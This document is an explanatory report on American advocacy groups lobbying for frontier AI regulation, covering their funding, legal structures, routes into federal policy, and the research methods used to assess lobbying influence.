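# Advocacy organisations working on AI policy in Washington and how their influence on government is assessed

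## The organisations, their money and the rules they work under

Since 2023 a group of American nonprofits has pressed the federal government to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are advocacy organisations, meaning nonprofits that try to change public policy through lobbying, research, public campaigns or placing staff in government. They worry most about large-scale harms, such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, new biological weapons, or people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Their demands range from safety tests and reporting duties to an international treaty that would halt development.

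Most of the newer groups appeared soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded new groups, most of them with ties to effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and its donors fund much AI safety work. AI companies and their investors also lobby, with far more money and mostly for lighter rules.

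Federal officials have grown more concerned about advanced AI over the same years. The advocates may have caused this, or they may have arrived just as the technology itself began to alarm people. Neither side's account is neutral, because advocates raise money on their successes and their opponents find it useful to present AI regulation as the project of a few rich donors.

### What each legal form allows

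Most of these groups are one of two kinds of nonprofit, each named after a paragraph of the federal tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, it must stay out of election campaigns entirely and keep its lobbying within a limit. Lobbying ordinarily means direct contact with lawmakers, officials or their staff to influence a decision, but tax law counts only attempts to influence legislation towards this limit. A charity can therefore press the White House over an executive order without using up any of its allowance.

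By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, which is a vague limit. A charity can instead choose a fixed formula by making the 501(h) election. Its annual lobbying limit is then 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, capped at $1 million. A charity that spends $1 million a year can put $175,000 into lobbying, of which at most a quarter ($43,750) may be spent urging the general public to contact lawmakers. The formula counts only money, so volunteers who travel to Washington at their own expense use up none of the allowance. This suits a group like PauseAI US, whose founder describes choosing this option in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*.

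A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity. Donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Neither kind of nonprofit has to publish its donors' names, though gifts from foundations and other charities appear in the givers' own tax returns. Many groups run both a charity for research and education and a 501(c)(4) "action fund" for lobbying.

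Political action committees (PACs) are set up to raise and spend money on elections. An ordinary PAC can take at most $5,000 a year from any one person and give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) started in research. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, co-founded it in San Francisco. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile drawn from tax filings, dates its formation to April 2022. Its early programmes, which had little to do with Congress, were a workshop on machine learning safety, a fellowship for philosophers and a competition to detect trojans (hidden malicious behaviour planted in a model). In 2022 it took in $6.66 million, spent $817,000 and had five employees.

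Grants continued at about that rate. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles grants from tax returns, records $13.0 million from nine grantmakers across 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $9.2 million of it. Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $2.5 million, and OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333.

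CAIS describes itself as a 501(c)(3) that works to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI (Center for AI Safety, 2025). People outside the field know it mainly for a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company heads were among the signatories. CAIS characteristically works through statements like this, and it can gather experts whose names a congressional office will recognise. It began lobbying after the statement, and Matsakis reported that it had registered its first federal lobbyist by October 2023.

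The same year, it set up a 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. According to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, the fund had two employees in 2023, revenue of $718,870 and expenses of $139,139. These start-up figures are three years old and a poor guide to its present size. Its executive director, Varun Krovi, is a former Capitol Hill chief of staff. The fund's *Action Fund Team* credits him with a key role in two earlier federal efforts: the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises domestic chip-making, and the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

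The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund lists its priorities as American leadership in AI chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware, preventing malicious use, and American leadership in international cooperation on safety. It promises to "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and guard against threats to national security. Anyone who knew CAIS only from the 2023 statement might not recognise this programme. Both parties in Congress already use this language. The group's influence is also harder to isolate because defence officials and chip companies want several of the same things for their own reasons.

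### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) looks more like a conventional Washington lobby. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023 as a 501(c)(4). Carson is president and Gastfriend is executive director. In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, ARI calls itself bipartisan and says it works on current harms, national security and emerging risks, a broader range than extinction risk alone.

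ARI's 2024 tax return, reproduced on Siviq, a website of nonprofit filings, gives the most detailed account of how it works. Revenue rose from about $502,000 in 2023 to $5.24 million in 2024, though $3.1 million of that was pledges that donors had not yet paid. At the end of the year ARI held about $265,000 in cash and savings, enough for roughly five weeks of spending at the 2024 rate. It had eight employees and spent $2.59 million. A little over half, $1.36 million, went on "advocacy and lobbying", which ARI describes as building relationships with policymakers and their staff in Congress and the executive branch. It spent $542,000 on policy research and $180,000 on communications and coalition work.

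ARI spent much of its lobbying money on people with government experience. It paid $463,000 to Douglass Calidas, its senior vice-president for government affairs. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists his earlier jobs as chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin. His colleague Satya Thallam had been senior counselor at the White House budget office and chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee. ARI also paid two outside lobbying firms a total of $467,500, and paid the law firm DLA Piper $118,000 for advocacy and policy advice. Carson worked ten hours a week without a salary. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses in one disclosure that October.

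ARI has a sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, with Carson as president and Gastfriend as executive director. It took in $4.63 million in 2024, its first and partial year, according to the return on Siviq. It had no employees and reported no lobbying. Nearly all its spending was a $935,000 grant to the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit known for its seminars, as part of a programme to educate policymakers about AI. Figures for the 501(c)(4) alone therefore leave out almost half of the $9.9 million that the two bodies raised that year. The arrangement also makes their lobbying budget hard to define, because tax law treats an event that teaches congressional staff about AI risk as education, even if it changes their views.

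ARI's ten stated principles, such as regulating according to risk, avoiding regulatory capture and maintaining America's lead, are broad enough that few people would object to them. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups made more specific demands. They asked for binding safety standards set by government rather than companies, mandatory independent audits of advanced models, and minimum federal standards that states could exceed. The last demand concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption has been the most persistent fight in American AI policy.

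That fight explains why ARI, a Washington group, opened a state arm in September 2026 to track bills in all 50 states and offer expertise to state lawmakers. Carson argued, in Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*, that industry was already "investing heavily and moving fast" in the states.

ARI is not a super PAC, although some write-ups call it one. It has a small ordinary PAC. ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows $163,343 raised from January to 3 June 2026, $107,000 given to candidates and other committees, and no independent spending. The recipients include a Republican senator, Jon Husted of Ohio, and a Democratic representative, Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon. One donor had given $10,000 for the year, double the legal maximum for an ordinary PAC, and the PAC was arranging a refund. Super PACs have no such limit.

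The confusion probably arises because Carson is also one of the leaders of Public First Action (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). That group is a separate 501(c)(4) with ties to three election committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. By the end of June 2026 it said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), about fifteen times ARI's 2024 revenue. Treating the two groups as one would greatly overstate ARI's resources and credit its lobbyists with whatever the election money achieved.

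### PauseAI US

PauseAI US wants frontier AI development to stop until it is safe to proceed. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked at the EA-linked research group Rethink Priorities, founded and runs it. It is a 501(c)(3), separate from the international PauseAI, which has different leaders. Elmore began as a lone organiser, living on a small grant and individual gifts of $400 to $10,000. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she described plans for a 501(c)(4) action fund.

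Its central demand is an international treaty. On a volunteering site, PauseAI US says this would involve government regulation of the chips needed to train and run the most powerful models, and a pause on training runs above a threshold of computing power. Systems below the threshold would stay in use. On its donation page, however, PauseAI US says it expects to have most of its effect by "moving the Overton window", the range of policies that people treat as respectable, so that milder safety measures become easier to pass. This strategy is reasonable but very hard to evaluate, because a group that aims to make other people's moderate proposals look sensible can claim a share of almost any success, and such claims are hard to disprove.

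The group's daily work is organising volunteers. It trains local leaders, who run petitions and events and set up meetings between constituents and their representatives. It reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers and over 5,000 calls and emails. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by a participant who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, describes a conference for volunteers in Washington. They made signs and took a lobbying workshop, where they were told to speak frankly, stay nonviolent and follow the law scrupulously. The organising director, Felix De Simone, had booked meetings with congressional offices for at least sixty people. If an office had no slot available, volunteers dropped in, left material and asked for a contact.

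Most of those meetings were with staff. The participant had one appointment with a member of Congress, Veronica Escobar of Texas, who got stuck in a vote and could only say hello. So the 194 "meetings with lawmakers" very likely include many with aides, as is normal in all lobbying. The participant found the meetings encouraging but hard to read, since it is a staffer's job "to be polite and friendly". The same visit included a protest at the Capitol, which attracted little notice from passers-by.

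PauseAI US has a tiny budget by Washington standards. Grantable's *Pauseai Us* records a single grant of $100,000 in 2024, through Manifold for Charity. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) announces another of $200,000. One of the group's fundraisers sought $10,000 for two years of software to track constituents' calls, and had raised $6,375 from nine supporters. By comparison, ARI paid each of its outside lobbying firms more than $200,000 in 2024.

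### The wider field

The coalition now extends well beyond people who came to Washington over existential risk. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies signed the September 2026 letter alongside the CAIS Action Fund. PauseAI US and ControlAI did not sign. Both want a halt to the most dangerous AI development, which is considerably more than the signatories requested.

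| Group | Main methods | Main demand | Signed the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Open letters, grants, lobbying | Binding safety standards; no superintelligence until it can be built safely and with public support | Yes |
| Encode AI | Youth organising, state and federal bills | Legal duties for frontier developers; no weakening of state laws | Yes |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Media work and public education | Safeguards on advanced AI | Yes |
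| ControlAI | Briefings for individual lawmakers, public campaigns | A prohibition on superintelligence | No |
| Public Citizen | Consumer advocacy, lobbying, litigation | Company accountability; no preemption of state protections | Yes |
| Common Sense Media | Research, product ratings, state bills | Protection of children, especially from chatbots | Yes |

A long list of signatories makes it harder to show who influenced a legislator. Public Citizen has lobbied Congress since the 1970s, and Common Sense Media has fought technology companies over issues affecting children for two decades. If a senator adopts the letter's position on state laws, any of the signatories could have influenced that decision, as could parents in the senator's state.

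### Who pays

The largest institutional funder is Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna. Matsakis found that it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI models by October 2023, and that it funded several of the new policy groups. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, supplied about 70% of the recorded grants to CAIS for 2023 and 2024. Gastfriend said in 2023 that he was paying for ARI entirely himself. ARI's later list of supporters includes Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and several individuals, among them both founders.

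The share of ARI's money that comes from Coefficient Giving is uncertain. An automated profile on Impala, a grants database, lists $16.8 million from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund but gives no dates. ARI's total revenue through the end of 2024 was about $5.7 million, so if the figure is right, most of the money must have come after 2024. The figure should be treated as unconfirmed until someone checks it against a filing.

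Critics treat this concentration as evidence that donors with one worldview have bought influence over policy. Matsakis argued more mildly that lawmakers who want good AI policy also need to hear from people outside this circle, and noted that Gastfriend had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard. One couple's giving did help several of these organisations reach their present size, but that doesn't show who decides what they ask for or whether officials listened. ARI says it operates "fully independently" of its donors, but one would expect it to say that whether or not it were true.

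PauseAI US has received most of its funding from small donors and the Future of Life Institute. The institute's money came largely from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

The groups differ on whether they accept corporate money. ARI refuses gifts from for-profit companies and from anyone outside the United States. The rule does not cover companies' employees, and an Anthropic staff member gave ARI's PAC $5,000 in May 2026. CAIS's OpenAI grant came from the company's nonprofit side. PauseAI US says it does not work with AI companies at all because people who depend on them are too easy to capture. Carson runs ARI but also helps to run Public First Action, which accepted $20 million from Anthropic.

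### The industry side

Anthropic's gift is also the clearest sign that "the AI industry" has no single position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, funded a group that wants stronger oversight. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen have backed a rival super PAC, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in pledged spending on friendly candidates. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, present rapid development and light regulation as crucial to the race with China. Both sides say they want a national regulatory framework, but they disagree about how strict it should be and whether it should override state laws.

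Industry and its allies use the same legal forms as the advocates. Build American AI and Innovation Council Action are both 501(c)(4)s. The first promotes the federal frameworks that OpenAI and Andreessen's firm prefer, and the second supports the Trump administration's own AI policy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that all of these groups can conceal their donors, but that at the time of writing only Public First Action, on the safety side, was passing money on to super PACs, which would otherwise have to name the people who fund them. Companies also employ lobbyists directly and act through trade associations, and that spending is far larger than the advocates' budgets.

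### Three routes into federal policy

Outsiders have the most chances to influence an ordinary bill. A member of Congress introduces it, usually after staff have drafted and circulated it. A committee may hold a hearing, amend the text and vote on it. The bill then needs a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and both chambers must pass identical text before the president signs it. An advocacy group can supply language to the drafters, find co-sponsors, brief a witness, or get constituents to call before a vote. The FRONTIER Act shows that advocacy can be useful even before a bill is introduced. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first circulated a discussion draft that critics thought preempted state laws too broadly, and the version they introduced in July 2026 was narrower, according to Route Fifty.

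A bill can fail at any of those stages, and most do, so advocates and industry alike find it much easier to block a bill than to pass one. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had been in the Senate Commerce Committee for months when PauseAI's volunteers came to Washington. The organisers asked them to request a hearing on extinction risk from members of the foreign affairs and commerce committees, and to urge senators on Commerce to push for a floor vote. But *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* records that the volunteers in the New Jersey group had only Democrats to visit, and Democrats had little influence over committees that Republicans controlled.

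The defence authorisation act is a way round some of this. Congress has passed this military policy bill every year for more than six decades, and because almost no one wants to be responsible for its failure, members try to attach unrelated provisions to it. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write their own versions, other members propose amendments, and a small group of senior lawmakers settles the final text, often in private. Both chambers then vote on the whole package, with little or no chance to change it. An outside group therefore has to persuade perhaps a dozen people and their aides, rather than a majority of 535 legislators. The negotiators can include a provision that could never pass alone, or drop a popular one in the last week without anybody having to vote against it. This makes volunteers' phone calls less useful than they are for other bills, and makes it more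 useful to have someone who used to work for one of the negotiators.

The president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress. The order directs federal agencies to act under powers they already have, so it cannot create new offences or new spending, and the next president can quickly revoke it. White House staff write the text and circulate it to the agencies, and Justice Department lawyers review it. Outsiders can influence the text by knowing the drafters, by having given them ideas earlier, or by having placed people among them. After the president signs the order, the agencies carry it out, and many of them ask for public comments as they do, which gives groups without connections another chance to influence the policy.

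The three routes leave very different evidence. A bill produces drafts, amendments, hearing transcripts and recorded votes. The closing talks on a defence act leave two texts to compare and little record of what happened between them. A lobbyist who contributed a paragraph to an executive order may appear in the public record only through a quarterly report that lists the White House among the offices contacted. A policy adviser who contributed one but never registered as a lobbyist may not appear at all.

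## How influence on government is measured

Lobbying reports, drafts and recorded votes are good evidence of what advocates and officials did. They are much poorer evidence that the advocates changed anything. An organisation has influence over a decision if its work changed the chance of that decision:

influence = (chance of the outcome with the advocacy) − (chance of the outcome without it)

Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing without a group's lobbying and a 15% chance with it. The group's influence is five percentage points, which would be a very good result for a nonprofit with eight employees, but hardly anyone could detect it. In 85 cases out of 100, the bill fails and the group appears to have wasted its money. In the other 15, the group can announce a victory, although ten of those bills would have passed without it (assuming its lobbying never causes a bill to fail).

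The effect of lobbying on a bill's chances of passing has to be estimated, because Congress acts only once and nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what it would have done without the lobbying. Comparing bills that a group lobbied for with bills that it ignored gives a biased estimate, because groups choose which bills to lobby for. A small organisation picks bills that look winnable, so its bills will pass more often than others even if its lobbying does nothing. A company may spend the most when it is already losing, which makes its lobbying look less effective than it is. These biases run in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

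Influence is harder to measure when groups work in coalitions. If either of two groups could have persuaded a senator alone, removing one changes nothing, so the formula gives each group an influence of zero even though the pair decided the vote. For a letter with 20 signatories, it often makes more sense to assess what the whole coalition achieved. The result also depends on which outcome is measured, since a group can fail to get a bill passed but still change its wording, or get officials to pay attention to a problem they had ignored.

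### Money

People cite spending more than any other measure, mainly because federal law requires groups to report it. POGO, a government watchdog, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

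The advocates' figures are far smaller. Those in the table cover several periods, so they show the rough size of the gap but do not allow an exact comparison for the quarter. The figure for the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on the security risks of advanced AI, comes from Legis1, a service that summarises lobbying filings. The figure for the American Security Fund, which works on AI safety and biosecurity, comes from a U.S. Senate (2026) filing. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy* gives a 2024 total for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that closed in 2025. The same site gives one for the CAIS Action Fund, but its automated check could not verify that figure.

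| Organisation | Period | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Third quarter of 2026 | About $7.5 million |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Third quarter of 2024 | $230,000 |
| AI Policy Network | Third quarter, probably 2025 | $124,000, in-house only |
| American Security Fund | Second quarter of 2026 | $30,000 to one outside firm |
| CAIS Action Fund | All of 2025 | About $420,000 |
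| Center for AI Policy | All of 2024 | $281,964 |

The advocacy groups in the table spent about half a million dollars per quarter, excluding CAIP and counting one-fourth of the CAIS Action Fund's annual figure. The three companies spent fifteen times that. ARI has probably grown since 2024, and Legis1 lists its spending as $2.81 million without giving a period. If that were one year's lobbying, the ratio would drop to about eight to one. Including groups missing from the table, such as Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, would lower it further, while including Meta would raise it.

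It is less clear what the ratio compares. Anthropic favours more oversight than its rivals do, and it reported spending $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, against OpenAI's $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). This is at odds with the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", as he told POGO. POGO's growth rate implies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent about $6.1 million in that quarter, so Nvidia must have accounted for nearly half. Nvidia makes chips and has its own dispute with Washington over where it may sell them. The combined total therefore reflects how much large AI companies care about federal policy, but it is a poor measure of how much money opposes safety rules.

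Broader totals have the same weakness as an advocacy group's count of its meetings, because they measure activity and not its effect on policy. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI issues in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported that corporations and trade groups made up 91 of the top 100 employers of these lobbyists. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Public Citizen concludes that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". It may have, but Congress passes very few laws on any subject, and gridlock could have blocked regulation however many lobbyists there were.

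### What disclosure leaves out

An organisation with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter and employs someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their time lobbying. A former official who advises a company on strategy for one afternoon a week can stay below that threshold. On the form filed by The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026), organisations give a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, using one of three accounting methods. One method uses the lobbying law's definitions. The other two use the tax code's, which include appeals to the general public and lobbying of state legislatures but exclude many contacts with executive agencies, so two groups doing identical work can report different amounts.

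Each report gives one total for all the issues on which the organisation lobbied, so nobody outside Meta knows how much of its $5.9 million concerned AI. In *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, the Center for AI Policy counted nearly $20 million of lobbying by Microsoft since the start of 2023. It admitted that the share spent on AI was hard to specify, but still used the total as evidence that safety advocates were losing.

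Totals can also count the same money twice, because an outside firm reports its fees and its client is supposed to include those fees in its own figure. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* avoids this by taking the larger of the two figures for each organisation, which gives $5.33 billion for all federal lobbying in 2025. Adding them would have given more than $6.1 billion. The $420,000 for the CAIS Action Fund was reached by adding the two figures ($310,000 in-house and $110,000 for the firm Michael Best), so the true figure may be only $310,000. For the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, Legis1 found two reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter of 2026, both with the same firm and neither naming an area of interest. These could represent $220,000 of lobbying or one payment that appears twice.

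Lobbying reports omit much of the money that might influence policy. Research papers, fellowships, advertising and volunteers' phone calls mostly fall outside the law's definition of lobbying, and election spending is disclosed separately. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors before the midterms. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, guessed that influence campaigns truly cost three to ten times the disclosed lobbying spending. He gave no calculation, but a multiple of that size is plausible for both sides.

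Counting lobbyists instead of dollars isn't a much better way to measure influence. In 2024 several lobbyists at one firm represented both OpenAI and the CAIS Action Fund, so counts of industry lobbyists and safety lobbyists would include some of the same people. This is legal and fairly ordinary in Washington, where outside lobbyists have many clients. Green-Lowe, who had contrasted 299 corporate lobbyists with the handful working on AI safety, defended his number more narrowly, arguing that with that many people watching, industry was never going to miss a bill that threatened it. That seems right, but it concerns how well industry can monitor Congress, not how much it influences what Congress does.

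### Whether money predicts results

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues carried out the largest test of lobbying influence in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They drew a random sample of active lobbyists and asked each which issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, including many obscure ones that a study of famous fights would have missed. They interviewed more than 300 people and followed the issues for four years. On about six issues in ten, policy did not change. The side with more money, members or lobbyists was only slightly more successful than the other side.

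Money may still matter, because rich and poor groups often ended up on the same side, which evened out each side's total resources. The book also argues that existing policy reflects earlier contests, so a wealthy industry may need only to prevent change. In AI policy, the same budget should therefore achieve more for an advocate defending state laws from preemption than for one seeking a new audit requirement.

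Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) offers a reason why lobbying might matter without changing anyone's mind. In their model, a legislator cares about several issues but has limited staff time. A lobbyist who supplies facts, draft text and a list of likely supporters reduces the staff time needed to work on one of those issues, so the legislator does more about it even though her preferences stay the same. Hall and Deardorff compared their theory with existing research rather than collecting new data. The theory's main attraction is that it explains why lobbyists spend so much time with people who already agree with them, which makes little sense if lobbying consists of persuading or bribing opponents.

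If lobbying mainly helps legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, recorded votes are a poor measure of influence, because those legislators would have voted the same way anyway. The effect would appear in amendments offered, hearings requested and colleagues recruited, where a sympathetic office would otherwise have been too busy to act.

### Access and reputation

Access means being able to put a case to officials in person. It is easy to count and fairly easy to buy. In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that was requesting meetings with 191 congressional offices about a bill. Everyone due to attend had given money to political campaigns, but the requests randomly described them either as donors or only as local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the office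 knew it would be meeting donors. A member of Congress or a chief of staff agreed to attend in 12.5% of cases when the request mentioned donors and 2.4% when it did not.

Randomisation solves the problem of groups choosing their fights, so this is among the few results in the field that establish a cause. The experiment shows that donating increases access, but it was not designed to test whether the offices then acted differently on the bill. PauseAI US's 194 reported meetings suggest persistence by a group without big donors, but they too are evidence only of access.

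Personal connections are another kind of access. Senator Klobuchar's office will presumably answer emails from Douglass Calidas, her former chief of staff, who now lobbies for ARI. This access may give him influence, but the two may also have shared views for years, which could be why she hired him. If they agree on an AI bill, an outsider can't tell whether he persuaded her or she already held that view.

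Researchers can also ask insiders who has influence. Insiders know about private conversations, and they can discount a group that issues many press releases but takes no part in policy discussions. However, they tend to name whoever is famous or well funded, and they have interests of their own. A staffer who drafted a clause will rarely credit a lobbyist with it, and lobbyists have a reason to overstate their role to impress clients.

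The best-known interview study of industry influence on AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024). It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, the management of information in 9, and the industry's status and the media in 7 each. These counts indicate where experts expect capture to happen, but they don't measure how often it has happened or how much it has changed any rule. The sample is also small enough that a few different interviewees would have changed the order.

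Researchers could ask industry lobbyists the same questions about EA-funded groups. Critics of those groups also describe funded research, well-placed friends and control of the agenda, so a reputational study by a researcher hostile to the groups might well find that they had captured AI policy too.

### Comparing demands with decisions

Preference attainment compares what a group asked for with what government decided. The simplest version places policies on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest rule under discussion):

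attainment = 1 − |outcome − the group's position|

On a scale where 0 means no rule, each group's score is 1 minus the distance between its position and the outcome. If an advocacy group wants a rule at 0.8, a trade association wants 0.2, and Congress settles on 0.3, the advocacy group scores 0.5 and the association 0.9. The association got most of what it wanted, but it would have scored the same if Congress had been heading for 0.3 all along and had ignored both sides. To measure a group's influence, one would need to know what the outcome would have been without the lobbying and how much closer the real outcome was to the group's position. If Congress would otherwise have passed nothing, the advocacy group moved the outcome 0.3 towards its position and got almost everything available to it, despite its lower score.

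A group can also score well simply by favouring an outcome that was already likely. PauseAI US would score very badly because its position is at or beyond the end of most scales, and any success it had in moving the Overton window would show up in the scores of more moderate groups. Whoever calculates the score must also place a mixture of audits, liability rules and preemption on a single scale, which is a serious problem for a bill as complicated as the Senate's 2026 frontier AI bill.

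Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used a related method on a large scale in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposed policy changes from national opinion surveys between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with average incomes and those at the 90th percentile, and determined the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. When they analysed all three together, they found a large association between policy and the views of the affluent (a coefficient of 0.76), a substantial one with the positions of interest groups (0.56), and almost none with the views of average citizens (0.03).

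The evidence in Gilens and Page's study is too weak to prove that ordinary Americans have no influence on government, the claim that made it famous. Critics pointed out that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time. The study's statistical model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. AI safety groups often cite polls showing large majorities for regulation, but the study still gives some reason to doubt that public support alone will get a rule adopted.

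Federal agencies provide a better baseline than Congress does. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and then issues a final rule, so researchers can compare the two texts. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) made this comparison for more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Final rules tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. The study found no such influence for other commenters. Agencies might have made these changes for their own reasons, but the method does measure change, which simply comparing demands with results cannot do.

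### Copied text and public comments

Shared wording is among the more persuasive kinds of evidence, because two people rarely write the same long sentence by accident. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 lines of an 85-line House bill on financial derivatives, and that two paragraphs of the bill matched the bank's draft almost word for word. The bank clearly influenced the text, but it may not have influenced the policy, since the sponsors may have wanted to loosen the rule anyway and accepted free drafting help, as Hall and Deardorff would predict.

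Text matching depends on dates. If the group's text came first, the official may have copied it; if the official's draft circulated earlier, the group may have copied that, or both may have used a third document. The method also favours groups that add text, because an advocate who persuades a committee to delete a clause leaves no words to match. A good deal of lobbying on both sides of AI policy aims to delete clauses.

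Public comments provide a large body of text for testing these ideas. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 federal dockets about AI from 10 agencies for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. They began with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 with attachments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. After also removing supplementary documents, unreadable files and mass campaigns, they had 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited. When checked against comments annotated by hand, the model scored between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on the kind of citation, on a measure that accounts for both missed and false citations and has a maximum of 1.

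In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did, contrary to the expectation that companies might overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied heavily on websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as their members, which suggests that some firms leave the legal argument to their association.

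About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. More than half of the 779 commenters in this analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of those 38 were civil society organisations, more than from any other category. Supplying regulators with one's own research is therefore at least as common among advocates as in industry.

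Tran and colleagues suggest that companies' calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, because the companies cite so little evidence themselves. But citation counts can't show a company's motive, and a developer describing its own safety tests may have more information than any paper it could cite. The study also measures how much evidence agencies receive but doesn't track whether it affects their decisions. Its sample leaves out almost everything that a volunteer campaign would send, so the results don't apply to groups like PauseAI US. The omission is defensible, since earlier research found that mass comments have little effect on rules.

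Other research casts further doubt on treating a citation as a sign of success. A study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies were protecting themselves in court by showing that they had considered the objections. An advocacy group cited in a final rule may therefore have helped the agency defend the rule without changing it.

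### Process tracing

In process tracing, researchers reconstruct a decision step by step and consider what evidence they would expect to find at each step if the advocacy group had been a cause. The method is slow and covers only one decision, but it can use evidence that no statistical study would include, such as an email or the date on a draft.

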